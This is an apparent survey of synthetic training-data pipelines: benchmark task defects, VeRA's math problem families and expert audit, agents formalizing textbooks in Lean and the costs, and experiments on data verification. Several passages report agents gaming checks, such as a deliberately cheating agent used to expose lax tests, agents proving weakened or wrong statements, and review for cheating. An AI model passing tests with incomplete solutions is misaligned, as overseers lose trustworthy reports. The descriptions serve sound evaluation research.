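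SkillSynth used a model to sort failed runs by cause. The most common cause, at 42 percent, was that the agent skipped part of the instruction, followed by relying on a few quick checks of its own, at 30 percent. The six causes cover all the failures, and none of them is a faulty task, so the analysis shows how agents fail but could not have revealed broken tasks.

By contrast, DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed by a wide margin in the late rounds of Recursive Synthesis, passing only 17 percent of the tests on average in round 15. There is some evidence that the tasks are truly hard, since OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved a few of them in runs of more than 100 steps. Li and colleagues also audited whether the instructions protect agents from hidden requirements. The share of tasks with this protection rose from 38 to 64 percent over the fifteen rounds, so more than a third still lacked it at the end.

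Defects in human-written tasks are a reason for caution. The audit in *Benchmarks as Software* found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, although people had carefully selected the tasks and written their solutions. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* attributes the defects to changes in outside software after the tasks were written, limits too tight for valid solutions to finish, and instructions that did not match the tests. After the repairs, every task had been solved by at least one agent. Agents' scores rose by up to 12 points, so the defects had made the benchmark seem harder than it was. Terminal-Bench 4.0 fixed another 19 tasks.

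One remedy is to keep only tasks that agents sometimes solve. The pipeline in *CrossEnv* (2026) runs five attempts at each task and keeps it only if at least two succeed. This removes most tasks with impossible tests, but also many sound ones. An agent that solves a valid task a quarter of the time has only a 37 percent chance of succeeding at least twice in five attempts, so the pipeline would discard nearly two thirds of such tasks. Counting only the 62 percent of SkillSynth tasks that Hy3 Preview solved at least once would raise SkillSynth's cost per task from $27.3 to about $44.

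Successful attempts do not rule out tests that are too lax. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent that tries to pass the tests with an incomplete or incorrect solution. The pipeline discards every task on which this agent succeeds, and a model also examines ordinary successful runs for cheating and missing tools. A pipeline would need both honest attempts and attempts to cheat, because an unfairly strict test shows up when no honest agent passes, and a lax one when a dishonest agent does.

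### Gains on Terminal-Bench

Qwen3-32B scored 29.6 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.0 after training on SkillSynth's runs. Qwen 3 Coder, which is 15 times as large, scored 23.9 percent. Qwen3-32B scored 25.8 percent when trained on tasks from random combinations of skills and 21.3 percent when trained on single-skill tasks. SkillSynth's advantage over random combinations is not much larger than the margins of error, but its advantage over single-skill tasks is clear.

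FACET's developers took 1,200 of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's successful runs, fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen3.5 on them, and tested on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 17.6% | 24.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 27.3% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 40.8% | 47.6% |

Each gain amounts to about six or seven of the benchmark's 89 tasks. The scores can't be compared directly with SkillSynth's, because the base models are newer and version 2.1 corrected the defective tasks.

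Recursive Synthesis is a closer comparison for the largest model, since it fine-tuned the same Qwen3.5-27B. Its 11,531 runs raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 2 by 5.6 points, while FACET's 1,200 runs raised it by 6.8 points on the corrected version of the benchmark. FACET's strong result with less data may be due more to the model that solved the tasks than to the tasks themselves. Its runs came from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which scored 73 percent on the benchmark in FACET's tests, whereas Recursive Synthesis used Qwen3.5's own successful runs.

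## VeRA: mathematics problems with an expert audit after the automatic checks

An accepted command-line task can be hard or broken, and it is impossible to tell which from pass counts alone. *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides a better measure for mathematics problems. Experts solved questions that had already passed every automatic check and found faults in a quarter of the harder ones.

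Researchers at ByteDance and Princeton built VeRA to refresh mathematics benchmarks. A model may have seen a public test question during training, so a right answer may not show that it can solve the problem. VeRA replaces each fixed question with a program that generates new ones.

### From one problem to a family

A model, GPT-5 by default, reads a seed problem with a known answer and writes a question template, a generator that picks values for the blanks, and a program that checks the values and computes the answer. Together they define a family of questions. Here is one for a subtraction problem about apples:

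| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Template | {A} has n apples and gives {B} k of them. How many does {A} have left? |
| Generator | Picks whole numbers with 0 < k < n < 100, and two different names |
| Answer program | Checks that 0 < k < n and that the names differ, then returns n − k |

These plain variants keep the seed's computation, but VeRA also writes hardened variants that change it. In the hardened apple family, A then buys m more apples, and the program returns n − k + m. For each seed, VeRA collects up to five hardened questions, and a model picks the one it judges hardest for a separate set called H Pro.

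### Checking the apple family

Suppose the seed problem has 5 apples and 2 are given away, so the answer is 3. VeRA first compiles the generator and the answer program and runs them on sampled values. If the generator produced only impossible cases, such as giving away 9 of 4 apples, the answer program would reject them all, and the model would have to propose a new family.

VeRA then runs the answer program on the seed's numbers. A program that adds instead of subtracting returns 7 and fails. This check tests only one set of numbers, so the errors it catches depend on the seed. If the seed had 6 apples with 3 given away, a program that returned the number given away would get the correct answer, 3, and pass. Finally, another model checks the finished questions for contradictions and unclear wording.

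When k = 0, nobody gives anything away, and the answer is the number printed in the question. The condition 0 < k excludes this case, but only because the model happened to include it. If the model had allowed zero in both the generator and the answer program, the family would still run and still match the seed.

The hardened apple family has this weakness. Its answer program accepts m = 0, which reduces the question to the original subtraction, and only the generator's stricter limit prevents this. Neither program excludes m = k. Someone who has 12 apples, gives away 5 and buys 5 has 12 again, so a solver who ignores both steps gets the right answer. If every m from 1 to 99 is equally likely, this happens in one question in 99. Comparing answers will never expose the flaw, because the computed answer is correct.

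Hardened questions have no known answer to check against, so VeRA has GPT-5 judge the computed answer. GPT-5 sees that answer twice and three altered answers once each, in random order. The computed answer passes if GPT-5 gets at least four of the five right, which means approving the computed answer and rejecting the altered ones. Approving everything gets only two right and rejecting everything gets three, so neither is enough. A wrong computed answer can pass only if GPT-5 approves it at least once.

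On 50 test questions, this rule accepted one bad question and rejected three good ones. A stricter rule requiring five out of five accepted no bad questions but rejected 14 good ones. Cheng, Liu and colleagues chose the looser rule because experts would check the results anyway.

### Why harder seeds cost more

Model calls make up most of the cost of building a family, and harder seeds need more of them. All 1,319 seeds from GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, gave a working family on the first proposal. So did 56 of the 60 seeds from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students.

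Each call probably also costs more for a competition problem, because the model has to reason for longer. To write the apple program, the model only has to recognise a subtraction. One AIME seed gives the radii of a triangle's circumscribed and inscribed circles and asks for the product of two sides. The answer is 468, but the model has to find the rule that produces it, six times the product of the radii.

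Hardening adds more calls. In addition to the proposals, five accepted questions require five readings of the wording, 25 judgements and a final ranking.

Retries matter more for Beyond-AIME, a harder collection. Of its 100 seeds, 63 gave a working plain family on the first proposal and 89 did so within the limit of 20 proposals. This implies that each retry on the 37 seeds that failed at first succeeded only about 6 percent of the time, even though VeRA shows the model its earlier failures.

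### A thousand questions from one template

Once a family works, each further question needs only a run of the generator and the answer program on an ordinary computer. If a family costs F to build and v per question to run, N questions cost F/N + v each. For example, if a family cost $10 to build, F/N would be $10 for one question and 1 cent each for a thousand, and v is usually tiny.

The thousand questions aren't independent, though. The apple family has 4,851 possible pairs of numbers, and all of them test the same subtraction. A solver who gets one right will probably get the next one right. If ρ is the correlation between a solver's results on two questions from a family, N questions tell us as much about the solver as

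N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, a thousand questions are worth about two. With ρ = 0.1, they are worth about ten. An error in the answer program is shared in the same way and can spoil the whole family.

Repetition also matters in training. *OMEGA* (2025) uses 40 templates, and its experiments train on one template at a time when the aim is to teach a single narrow strategy. *Question Begets Question* (2026) forbids its problem-writing model from changing only the numbers in a problem, because that produces near-duplicates.

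Changing the numbers in a problem can change the reasoning it requires. Across 16 models, average accuracy fell from 84.5 percent on the AIME 2024 originals to 70.3 percent on plain variants, while on GSM8K it stayed at about 95 percent. Gemini 3 Pro solved an AIME problem about a regular octagon with randomly coloured corners, but failed on the version with 12 corners, which needs cases that do not arise with eight. Some variants of hard problems are therefore more useful for training or testing than their template suggests.

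### The expert audit

Six auditors with PhD-level training in scientific and technical fields solved the questions without seeing the answer programs. They then compared their answers with the computed ones and checked that each question was clear. A senior annotator settled disagreements, and the team rejected any question that remained in dispute.

The auditors accepted all 220 plain variants they checked, 120 from the AIME and 100 from Beyond-AIME, but did not check the 2,638 GSM8K variants. The 220 questions seem to come from only 149 working families, since VeRA restates the original question when it cannot build a family, as it did for 11 Beyond-AIME seeds. With no failures in 149 families, the true failure rate could be as high as 2 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

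The hardened questions did much worse. The AIME 1983–2001 set comes from old contests, and AMO-Bench is a collection of olympiad-level problems.

| Source | Set | Questions audited | Accepted at first | Accepted after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 1983–2001 | Hardened | 1,321 | 79.0% | 97.2% |
| AIME 2024 II | Hardened | 70 | 90.0% | 98.6% |
| Beyond-AIME | Hardened | 500 | 73.0% | 93.2% |
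| AMO-Bench | Hardened | 244 | 63.5% | 88.9% |
| AIME 2024 II | H Pro | 14 | 78.6% | 100% |
| Beyond-AIME | H Pro | 100 | 69.0% | 93.0% |
| AMO-Bench | H Pro | 50 | 54.0% | 88.0% |
| All | | 2,299 | 75.4% | 95.1% |

In total, the auditors accepted 1,733 questions at first. Repair recovered 454 of the 566 that failed, for a final set of 2,187. Some of these are probably counted twice, because VeRA picks the H Pro questions from the hardened pool.

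On Beyond-AIME, all 100 plain variants passed, but only 73 percent of the hardened questions built from the same seeds did, so the difficulty of the sources cannot explain the difference. The checks require a plain family to reproduce a known answer, but for a hardened one they rely only on a model's judgment.

Choosing the hardest questions also seems to select more faulty ones. On the three sources with both sets, 35 percent of the H Pro questions failed the first audit, compared with 28 percent of the hardened pool. Chance could explain a difference this small, but a higher failure rate among the H Pro questions makes sense, because a model ranking questions by difficulty can rank a faulty question as hard.

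Hardening did not always make problems harder. Average accuracy on AIME 2024 II fell from 84.9 percent on the seeds to 68.7 percent on the accepted hardened questions and 58.6 percent on H Pro. On AMO-Bench, it rose from 31.8 percent on the seeds to 44.6 percent on the hardened questions.

### Three errors that running the code did not catch

The first kind of error is a boundary mistake in the answer program. Suppose a question asks how many whole numbers there are from 3 to 10, including both, and the program computes 10 − 3. It runs without errors but returns 7 instead of 8. The repair is to correct the program.

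The second is a question that can be read in two ways, as in a sketch of a hardened problem in Cheng, Liu and colleagues' paper. The sketch builds on the triangle problem above, where O is the centre of the circle through the corners A, B and C, and I is the centre of the inscribed circle. The original problem makes the line IA perpendicular to OI. The hardened version sets the angle between them to 60 degrees, gives the circles radii of 15 and 5, and asks for AB × AC.

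If the angle at I between IA and IO is 60 degrees, the product is 600. But two lines that cross at 60 degrees also make an angle of 120 degrees, and if that is the angle at I, the product is 375. The answer program must use one of these angles, and the question as sketched does not specify which. Rewriting the template, for instance to name the angle AIO, would fix this. Running the program would never reveal the ambiguity, because it computes only one of the two answers.

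In the third kind, the generator picks numbers that remove the difficulty, as with m = k in the apple family, and the repair is to narrow the range. A plain variant in the paper comes close to this. Its seed asks for the number of ways to place white and black chips on a 5 × 5 grid so that every occupied row and column has one colour and no further chip fits. For a grid of r rows and c columns, the answer is

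(2^r − 2)(2^c − 2) + 2

which gives 902 for the seed. The variant uses a 1 × 2 grid. With a single row the first factor is zero, and the only arrangements left are the two in which both cells have the same colour. DeepSeek V3.2 got it wrong by solving for a 2 × 2 grid, so the variant did catch a careless reading, but little of the original problem remains. It probably belongs to the 220 plain variants that passed, since a trivial question can be clear and have the right answer.

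After each repair, the question went through validation again.

### What this implies for pipelines without an audit

Without the auditors, a quarter of VeRA's hardened questions would have entered the dataset with a fault. That rate does not apply directly to other subjects, and some faults, such as an unintended easy case, do less harm than a wrong answer. Still, it shows how misleading a small test of a validator can be, since the judge let through only one bad question in its 50-question trial. The trial tested whether answers were right, but two of the three kinds of error can occur even when the computed answer is right.

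The faults would also have been hard to notice afterwards, because removing or repairing them changed the models' average accuracy by less than two points on every set. Such faults do less harm in a benchmark than in reinforcement learning.

ATLAS has the same problem with weak contracts, because its machine check covers only what a model wrote down. ATLAS can at least test its contracts against known outputs, as VeRA does with plain variants. Pipelines that invent their own problems, such as VeruSyn, have no known outputs to test against and are more like VeRA's hardened mode.

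Auditing one question does not show that other questions from the same family have correct answers. If an answer program is wrong for 5 percent of the values that the generator can pick, an audit of one question will miss the fault 95 percent of the time. A training set of 1,000 questions from that family would contain about 50 wrong answers. If a pipeline will draw many questions from each family, experts would need to audit several questions per family, preferably with values at the edges of the allowed range.

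### The human share of the cost

Cheng, Liu and colleagues do not report the auditors' hours or pay, so the human share of the cost is unknown. The time can be roughly estimated from the AIME, which gives contestants three hours for 15 problems, or 12 minutes each. At that pace, solving the hardened questions once would take at least 400 hours, not counting repairs or disagreements. At an assumed wage of $50 an hour, that comes to $20,000. The model calls would have cost as much only if they averaged about $47 for each of the 429 seeds behind the questions.

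### Built for testing

Cheng, Liu and colleagues use the questions only to test models. They discuss training as a possible use and advise keeping some families out of the training set, because holding back only particular numbers would still let a model practise the computation that the test measures.

Others have trained models on similar problems. *Adaptive Problem Generation via Symbolic Representations* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train small models on problems from GSM8K and the harder MATH collection that a language model had modified in program form. *Code2Math* (2026) reports better scores on three AIME-based tests after training also included problems that coding agents had made harder. Experts who audited those problems largely agreed with the automatic judgements.

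## Formalizing textbooks in Lean: agents' bills and experts' salaries

The cost of VeRA's auditors is unknown, but Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues (2026) compared the cost of models and experts for a different job in *Automatic Textbook Formalization*. They had agents rewrite a graduate textbook in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, and concluded that this cost no more than the salaries of a team of experts.

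The project produced a library of checked mathematics rather than a training set, although Gloeckle and colleagues expect such libraries to supply training data later. It still follows the generate-check-repair pattern, and it is a rare case in which the researchers running the loop compare its cost with experts' pay.

### What it takes to formalize a book

Lean is both a programming language and a proof checker, like Isabelle. This is a small theorem with its proof:

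```
theorem small_sum (x : Nat) (h : x < 2) : x + 3 < 5 := by
  omega
```

The first line states that for any natural number x, if x is less than 2, then x + 3 is less than 5. The second line is the proof, which calls a built-in routine for whole-number arithmetic. Most theorems need many more lines. Lean's kernel, a small core program, checks every step, so a reader who trusts the kernel does not have to read the proof. If someone writes "sorry" instead of a proof, Lean gives a warning but provisionally accepts the theorem, so a team can write all the statements first and fill in the proofs later.

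Formalizing a textbook means translating its definitions, theorems and proofs into Lean. A theorem about permutations needs a definition of permutations and the basic facts about them. Many such definitions and facts already exist in mathlib, a library of about 2.1 million lines that volunteers have built over years. The team has to write whatever is missing. Formalizing even one section of a book usually requires domain experts, according to *M2F* (2026), which describes another system for translating textbooks.

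### Thirty thousand agent runs in a week

The book was Darij Grinberg's introduction to algebraic combinatorics, which is more than 500 pages long. Gloeckle and colleagues chose it because mathlib contains the book's prerequisites but little of its material. They marked 340 theorems and definitions as targets. In one week, 30,046 runs of Claude Opus 4.5 produced about 130,000 lines of Lean and 5,900 declarations (named definitions and theorems), including proofs of all the target theorems.

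A sketcher agent reads a chapter and writes its definitions and theorem statements, with "sorry" in place of each proof. Prover agents then fill in the proofs. Every agent works on its own copy of the library and submits a small change, typically around 100 lines. One reviewer agent compares the statements with the book, and another checks the code quality. The change enters the library only if both approve and the whole library still builds. Otherwise the agent gets a description of the problem and tries again, for up to ten rounds of review.

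Agents that get stuck describe the obstacle in a shared list of issues, and maintainer agents work through the list. A few other agents scan the library for duplicated code, close old issues and track progress on the targets.

| Agent | Runs | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Sketcher | 85 | under 0.1% |
| Prover | 8,704 | 30% |
| Maintainer | 6,467 | 54% |
| Mathematical reviewer | 6,797 | 5% |
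| Code reviewer | 6,805 | 2% |
| Issue, scan and progress agents | 1,188 | 10% |

Almost half the runs were reviews, but they used only 6 percent of the tokens. Runs that ended with a change in the library used only a fifth of the tokens. More than half went to runs that broke off, mostly because early versions of the software timed out and the researchers had to restart them.

The loop was worst at repairing definitions. The Bender–Knuth involution rearranges a grid of numbers by exchanging two consecutive values according to a matching rule, and the book takes five pages to define it and show that it works. Agents wrote two separate definitions of it for different parts of the book, and both were wrong. Provers then proved every lemma that held for the wrong definitions. When a lemma was false, they left comments and counterexamples, but none traced the problem to the definitions. Reviewers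 may have made this worse by insisting that changes should not undo existing proofs. A few times the researchers stopped the run and launched separate agents to report what was blocking the remaining targets.

### What the week cost

The agents read 83 billion tokens and wrote 561 million. They read so many because the model rereads the whole conversation at every turn. Providers charge about a tenth of the normal price for cached text that the model has already read. At full price the week would have cost $430,000.

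The logs did not record how much text came from the cache, so Gloeckle and colleagues estimated it. An average run had about 55 turns. If every turn adds the same amount of text, the share of input that is new is 2/(T + 1) for a run of T turns, or 3.6 percent here. They charged new text at three times the normal price, once for reading and twice for storing, and the rest at a tenth. The input then costs

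0.1 + 3 × 0.036 ≈ 0.21

of its full price, which is about $86,000. The output adds $14,000, for a total of $100,000, or about $200 per page and $300 per target.

Treating all runs as average does not change the $100,000 estimate much, since applying the same formula to each type of agent separately gives about $91,000. In similar work, Garg (2026), in *EconCSLib*, had agents translate research papers in economics and computation into Lean, and the logs show that 2.9 percent of the input was new. The $100,000 estimate is therefore probably close, if the system did use the cache.

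The total leaves out the eight machines that ran Lean and the time the researchers spent writing the software, watching the run and adjusting it. Token records for the first hours are also missing, which may be why the sketchers appear to have used almost no tokens. But the total also includes a good deal of waste, and Gloeckle and colleagues think better software alone could cut the cost by a factor of three to ten.

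### How long would experts need?

The paper does not give the number of experts, the months of work or the pay behind its salary comparison, so we can only work out which assumptions would make the comparison true. The table shows what experts would cost at three monthly rates, including overheads. The rates are round numbers for illustration, not market prices.

| Expert time needed | $5,000 a month | $10,000 a month | $15,000 a month |
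|---|---|---|---|
| 6 person-months | $30,000 | $60,000 | $90,000 |
| 12 person-months | $60,000 | $120,000 | $180,000 |
| 24 person-months | $120,000 | $240,000 | $360,000 |
| 48 person-months | $240,000 | $480,000 | $720,000 |

At $10,000 a month, the agents' $100,000 would pay for ten person-months. The question is whether experts could formalize 500 pages in that time.

At the seL4 team's pace of about 830 lines of proof a month, experts would write 8,300 lines in ten months, or 24 for each of the 340 targets, including helper lemmas. By comparison, two short results that agents formalized in a later project took about 130 and 150 lines, including supporting lemmas. Experts working at seL4's pace would therefore cost far more than the agents.

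Proofs about an operating system may be a poor guide to mathematics, though. If Lean experts wrote 5,000 lines a month and needed only a third as many lines as the agents, they would finish in under nine months and cost about $87,000, slightly less than the agents. The paper gives no evidence that experts would be that fast on material mathlib lacks, so the claim looks right for experts working by hand, but it depends on an assumption about speed that the paper does not state.

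The cost also depends heavily on the book. In *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale*, Rammal, Patel and colleagues (2026), largely the same team, ran a newer system on 26 textbooks and finished 2,855 of 4,007 target statements, or 71 percent. Their resulting library, ATLAS, is unrelated to the Dafny pipeline of the same name. They report using the equivalent of 183 billion ordinary input tokens. At $5 per million, the price behind Gloeckle and colleagues' figures, that is about $916,000, or $321 per finished statement. An introduction to real analysis, most of which mathlib already covers, cost about $17 per statement. Lecture notes on representations of Lie groups cost about $3,100 per statement, and the system finished only 40 percent of them.

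The newer system tracks dependencies between tasks, one of the improvements Gloeckle and colleagues had proposed, but its average cost per statement was no lower. This is weak evidence against the predicted savings, because the two systems formalized different books. Rammal and colleagues estimate that their system is cheaper per line than experts, but concede that experts write better Lean. Comparing cost per line also favors agents, because they tend to write more lines for the same result.

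### A rule that compiles and proves too much

Lean can check whether a proof establishes its formal statement, but not whether that statement matches the textbook's meaning. Dafny and Verus have the same limitation with specifications.

In *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science*, Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026) used agents and human experts to formalize a logic textbook and turned the result into LCS-Bench, a set of tests for models. The book defines a system of proof rules, including one for statements that begin "for all". This rule lets a person prove that every x has some property by proving it for a single y, provided that y is arbitrary, meaning that it does not appear in any of the assumptions.

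The book puts this condition at the end of a long definition, and the agent left it out. Without it, someone can assume that y is even and then apply the rule to conclude that every number is even. Lean accepted the definition because a definition of unsound proof rules is still a valid definition.

The mistake was discovered only because a later theorem depended on the rule. The agent repeatedly failed to prove the theorem and could not tell whether the proof was hard or the definition was wrong. An expert traced the dependencies and restored the condition. A completeness theorem, for instance, would not have exposed the fault, because it states that every valid formula has a proof, and this stays true when a broken rule allows extra proofs.

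Repair with Lean's error messages fixes few such faults. Feng and colleagues asked models to translate the book's items and compared the results with their own reference versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote Lean that compiled for 57 percent of the items in a single attempt. When it could run Lean and revise, the share that compiled rose to 98.5 percent, but the share that matched the reference rose only from 15 to 18 percent. The comparison rejects some valid translations, but it was equally strict both times.

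Gloeckle and colleagues relied on their reviewer agents to keep the combinatorics statements faithful, and spot-checked key ones by hand. In *Formalizing Numerical Analysis*, Meek, Ge and colleagues (2026) later had a language model judge whether each Lean statement in the library implies the book's statement. It judged that 253 of 1,438 (18 percent) did not. In a second test, one model translated the Lean back into English without seeing the book, and another compared the translation with the book's version. This flagged 19 percent.

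The two tests agreed on only 78 percent of statements, which implies that both flagged roughly 8 percent. Both the overall rate of faulty statements and the list of them are therefore uncertain. Two of the auditors checked 20 of the model's verdicts from a different project, their own formalization of a numerical analysis textbook. They agreed with all ten passes and eight of the ten failures. One theorem in that book covers square matrices of every size, but the agents had proved it only for sizes one to seven.

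Added assumptions are another common fault, both in this audit and in *ProofVMM* (2026), an audit of other Lean proofs. But an added assumption sometimes corrects the textbook. Mathematicians who reviewed one of Rammal and colleagues' books found a theorem that is false as printed, and the agents had added the condition that makes it true. *From Lecture Notes to Lean* (Shum, 2026) describes an agent that found a counterexample to a theorem in Shum's own probability textbook. The theorem's statement omitted a condition that the surrounding text had assumed. Someone who knows the subject has to decide whether an added assumption is a fault or a correction.

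### Paying for the check

By July 2026, the library from Garg's project had 20 fully formalized papers, 14 of them Garg's own, and nearly a million lines of Lean. The tokens logged up to early June, when 13 papers were finished and about five were in progress, would cost $16,416 at list prices, or between $900 and $1,300 per paper. The full price may be higher, because Garg often used a faster mode that costs about twice as much. Garg actually paid much less, because the tokens came with a subscription that OpenAI provided for free.

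A person checking a paper does not need to read the proofs. Garg's system collects the paper's definitions and theorems in one short file and shows each beside the original, so that a reviewer can mark whether they match. But people have rarely used it, and Garg relies mainly on a language model's verdicts. The model is the same kind of agent that wrote the translations, so it may miss the same errors. Even a careful reviewer could miss an error in the shared library. If a theorem states that a function is convex, someone also has to check the library's definition of convexity. Garg, who has not written any of the Lean, admits being unable to tell whether one of the definitions is right.

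Feng and colleagues checked their library themselves. It has 85,000 lines and covers 327 items in the benchmark. The experts, who all had graduate training in logic and programming languages, spent about six person-months on it, working through more than 600 issues and rewriting roughly 30 percent of the major definitions, implicit assumptions and core theorems. At $10,000 a month, their time would cost about $60,000, or $183 per item, excluding model calls, whose cost the paper does not report. Even then, only 81 of the 145 theorems and lemmas had complete machine-checked proofs.

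The combinatorics library would need some of the same work before anyone could rely on all of it. Checking the 1,438 statements in the audit at 15 minutes each would take an expert about 360 hours, or a little over two months, and cost about $22,000. If each of the 340 targets instead took as much expert time as an LCS-Bench item, the work would take just over six months and cost $62,000. The second estimate is probably too high, because Feng and colleagues built their theory without mathlib and translated many rules from diagrams.

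With that work included, the combinatorics textbook would cost between $122,000 and $162,000 instead of $100,000. Agents would still be cheaper than experts working by hand if the experts needed more than 12 to 16 months.

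## Whether verified data trains better models

Expert checks would make the combinatorics library considerably more expensive. Whether such spending is worthwhile for training data depends on how much stricter checking of the examples improves the model. Most of the pipeline papers discussed so far did not measure this, and ATLAS found a gain from its extra checks on one benchmark and almost none on another. Several other groups have trained the same model on more and less strictly checked data, with mixed results.

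### Stronger tests and more tests

Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) ran the widest range of these experiments in *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*. The researchers, who work at the AI company Cohere, fine-tuned its base model Command 7B on programming problems with solutions. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the problems, tests and solutions, and could retry a hard problem using feedback from the failed run. Each training set usually had 70,000 of these synthetic examples, 70,000 from public collections of competition problems, and a small share of unrelated tasks. The researchers varied the rule for admitting a synthetic solution and trained each version three times. They measured the share of problems the model solved at the first attempt, averaged over six benchmarks.

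DeepSeek wrote three kinds of tests. The prompt for plain tests contained only the problem. The prompt for edge-case tests also included a solution and the existing tests, with instructions to cover cases those tests missed. The prompt for contrast tests contained several candidate solutions, with instructions to write tests that at least one of them would fail. For example, if one candidate for the digit-sum problem mishandled negative numbers, the contrast prompt would push the model towards a test like −456.

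When solutions had to pass every test, the model trained with edge-case tests scored 3 points higher than the one trained with plain tests, and contrast tests added another point. The best model scored 7 points above the base model, so training with plain tests accounted for about 3 points of the gain.

Adding more tests of the same kind worked less well. Requiring a solution to pass two tests instead of one raised the score by 3 points, but the score fell again with three or four tests. Gureja and colleagues had another model grade the difficulty of the accepted problems and found that each added test disproportionately removed hard problems.

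Errors in the tests can produce this effect even when the solutions are right. Suppose each test wrongly rejects 5 percent of correct solutions to easy problems and 20 percent of correct solutions to hard ones. If the errors are independent, 81 percent of the correct solutions to easy problems will pass four tests, but only 41 percent of the correct solutions to hard problems will.

The tests were unreliable. Programming experts reviewed 300 Python samples and judged 21 percent of the plain test sets correct and complete, and another 54 percent correct but missing cases. Of the solutions that failed the model's tests, 49 percent passed tests written by junior experts. Some of these solutions may still be wrong, since the junior experts could also have missed cases, but many were probably good examples that the pipeline would have thrown away.

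### What strict checking discards

To measure how much the lost problems mattered, Gureja and colleagues trained models on two sets of different difficulty. One set was 40 percent hard, 40 percent medium and 20 percent easy problems, and the other was 20 percent hard, 40 percent medium and 40 percent easy. The model trained on the harder set scored 6 points higher, a bigger gain than any improvement to the tests produced.

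To find enough hard problems, the researchers had to accept solutions that passed only 60 percent of their tests. The experiment therefore shows that hard problems are valuable even with loosely checked solutions, but not that loose checking is better than strict checking on the same problems.

A separate experiment varied the share of tests a solution had to pass while keeping the dataset size fixed. Requiring 60 to 80 percent generally produced better models than requiring 100 percent, but the effect depended on the tests. On LBPP, one of the harder benchmarks, lowering the requirement to 70 percent raised the score by about a point with edge-case tests and reduced it by half a point with plain ones. Differences this small are hard to distinguish from chance, but the direction makes sense because a solution that passes 70 percent of a weak test set may be badly wrong.

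A model's judgement also worked in place of the tests. Models trained on solutions that GPT-4.1 mini or Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged correct scored about as well as the one trained with edge-case tests, even though the tests had selected only about a third of each judge's picks.

### Why Gureja and colleagues still keep the check

To test correctness separately from difficulty, Gureja and colleagues collected 41,000 problems for which DeepSeek had produced both a solution that counted as correct and one that counted as incorrect. They trained one model on the correct solutions and another on the incorrect ones, and the first scored 3 points higher. Because the problems were identical, the difference must come from the solutions.

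On average, the "correct" solutions passed 85 percent of their tests and the "incorrect" ones passed 5 percent. A program that fails 19 tests out of 20 is usually completely broken. The harder decision in a pipeline is whether to keep a program that fails one test out of eight, and the experiment does not cover that case. The experiment also leaves out the hardest problems, because it included only problems that DeepSeek solved at least once.

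Gureja and colleagues conclude that a pipeline should keep its check but recalibrate it, with better tests, some tolerance for near misses and enough hard problems. They also found that Command 7B trained on model-written solutions scored within a point of the same model trained on human-written solutions to the same problems, although they consider the human solutions more varied.

Strict checking can also reduce the variety of solutions to a single problem, if unusual solutions fail tests written for the usual one. In an appendix, Gureja and colleagues trained on one, two or five solutions per problem, drawn from several models. Training on two or five gave better scores than training on one. They describe the extra solutions as correct, but the selected solutions passed only about half their tests on average, so the result is stronger evidence for variety in general than for variety among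 correct solutions. The problems stayed the same, so the larger sets probably also contained more examples, which could explain some of the gain.

*Terminal-Universe* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to use a fixed budget to expand a training dataset. The researchers rebuilt working environments from recordings of command-line agents, then had Qwen3.7-Max write and solve new tasks in them. They started with 17,558 environments, each with one task and one solution, doubled the dataset in each of the three ways, and fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on each version.

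| Training data | Examples | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting set | 17,600 | 53.2% |
| A second solution to each task | 35,100 | 53.9% |
| A second task in each environment | 35,100 | 53.8% |
| Twice as many environments | 35,100 | 56.0% |

A second solution added almost nothing. Even the gain from new environments was smaller than the typical variation between runs, 2 to 4 points. The results may differ from those of Gureja and colleagues because Wu and colleagues took both solutions from the same model, so the second probably resembled the first.

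### When wrong examples do little harm

Wu and colleagues also trained with and without the runs that failed their tests. On tasks within a single codebase, the model scored 56.4 percent when trained on the 25,400 passing runs and 56.0 percent when trained on all 35,100. On harder tasks that required reading a second codebase, it scored 55.4 percent with the 3,500 passing runs and 53.2 percent with all 7,100. The 2.2-point difference could be due to chance, but the passing runs did at least as well with half the data, which saves training time.

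Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025, *Shape of Thought*) had a larger model write step-by-step solutions, sorted them by whether the final answer was right, and fine-tuned small models on each group. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a small Gemma model learned more from the solutions with wrong answers than from correct solutions written by people. The researchers suggest this happened because the wrong solutions still contained many valid steps and because models learn more easily from text written by a similar model.

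Wrong answers did more harm on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver must combine three or four given numbers to reach a target.

| Small model | Trained on wrong answers | Trained on right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 16% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21% | 38% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 18% | 34% |

All three models started near zero, so their later scores show that training on even the wrong solutions helped, but training on correct ones helped about twice as much. A failed Countdown attempt never shows a combination that works, but a wrong answer to a MATH problem may come from a single mistake in otherwise sound reasoning.

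*SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026) found no clear benefit from checking generated training data for software agents. An agent makes a change to a codebase, a model writes a description of the change, and the agent tries to reproduce the change from the description. The check measures agreement, the share of lines in the first change that reappear in the second. Models trained on up to 7,400 examples scored about the same whether the data had 0, 25, 75 or 100 percent agreement.

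This is weak evidence that correctness does not matter. Even 100 percent agreement only means that the second change matches the first, which nobody tested. The difference was also close to statistical significance (p = 0.066) with only three runs per level. Shen and colleagues expect that checking may become necessary once a model has learned all it can from unchecked runs.

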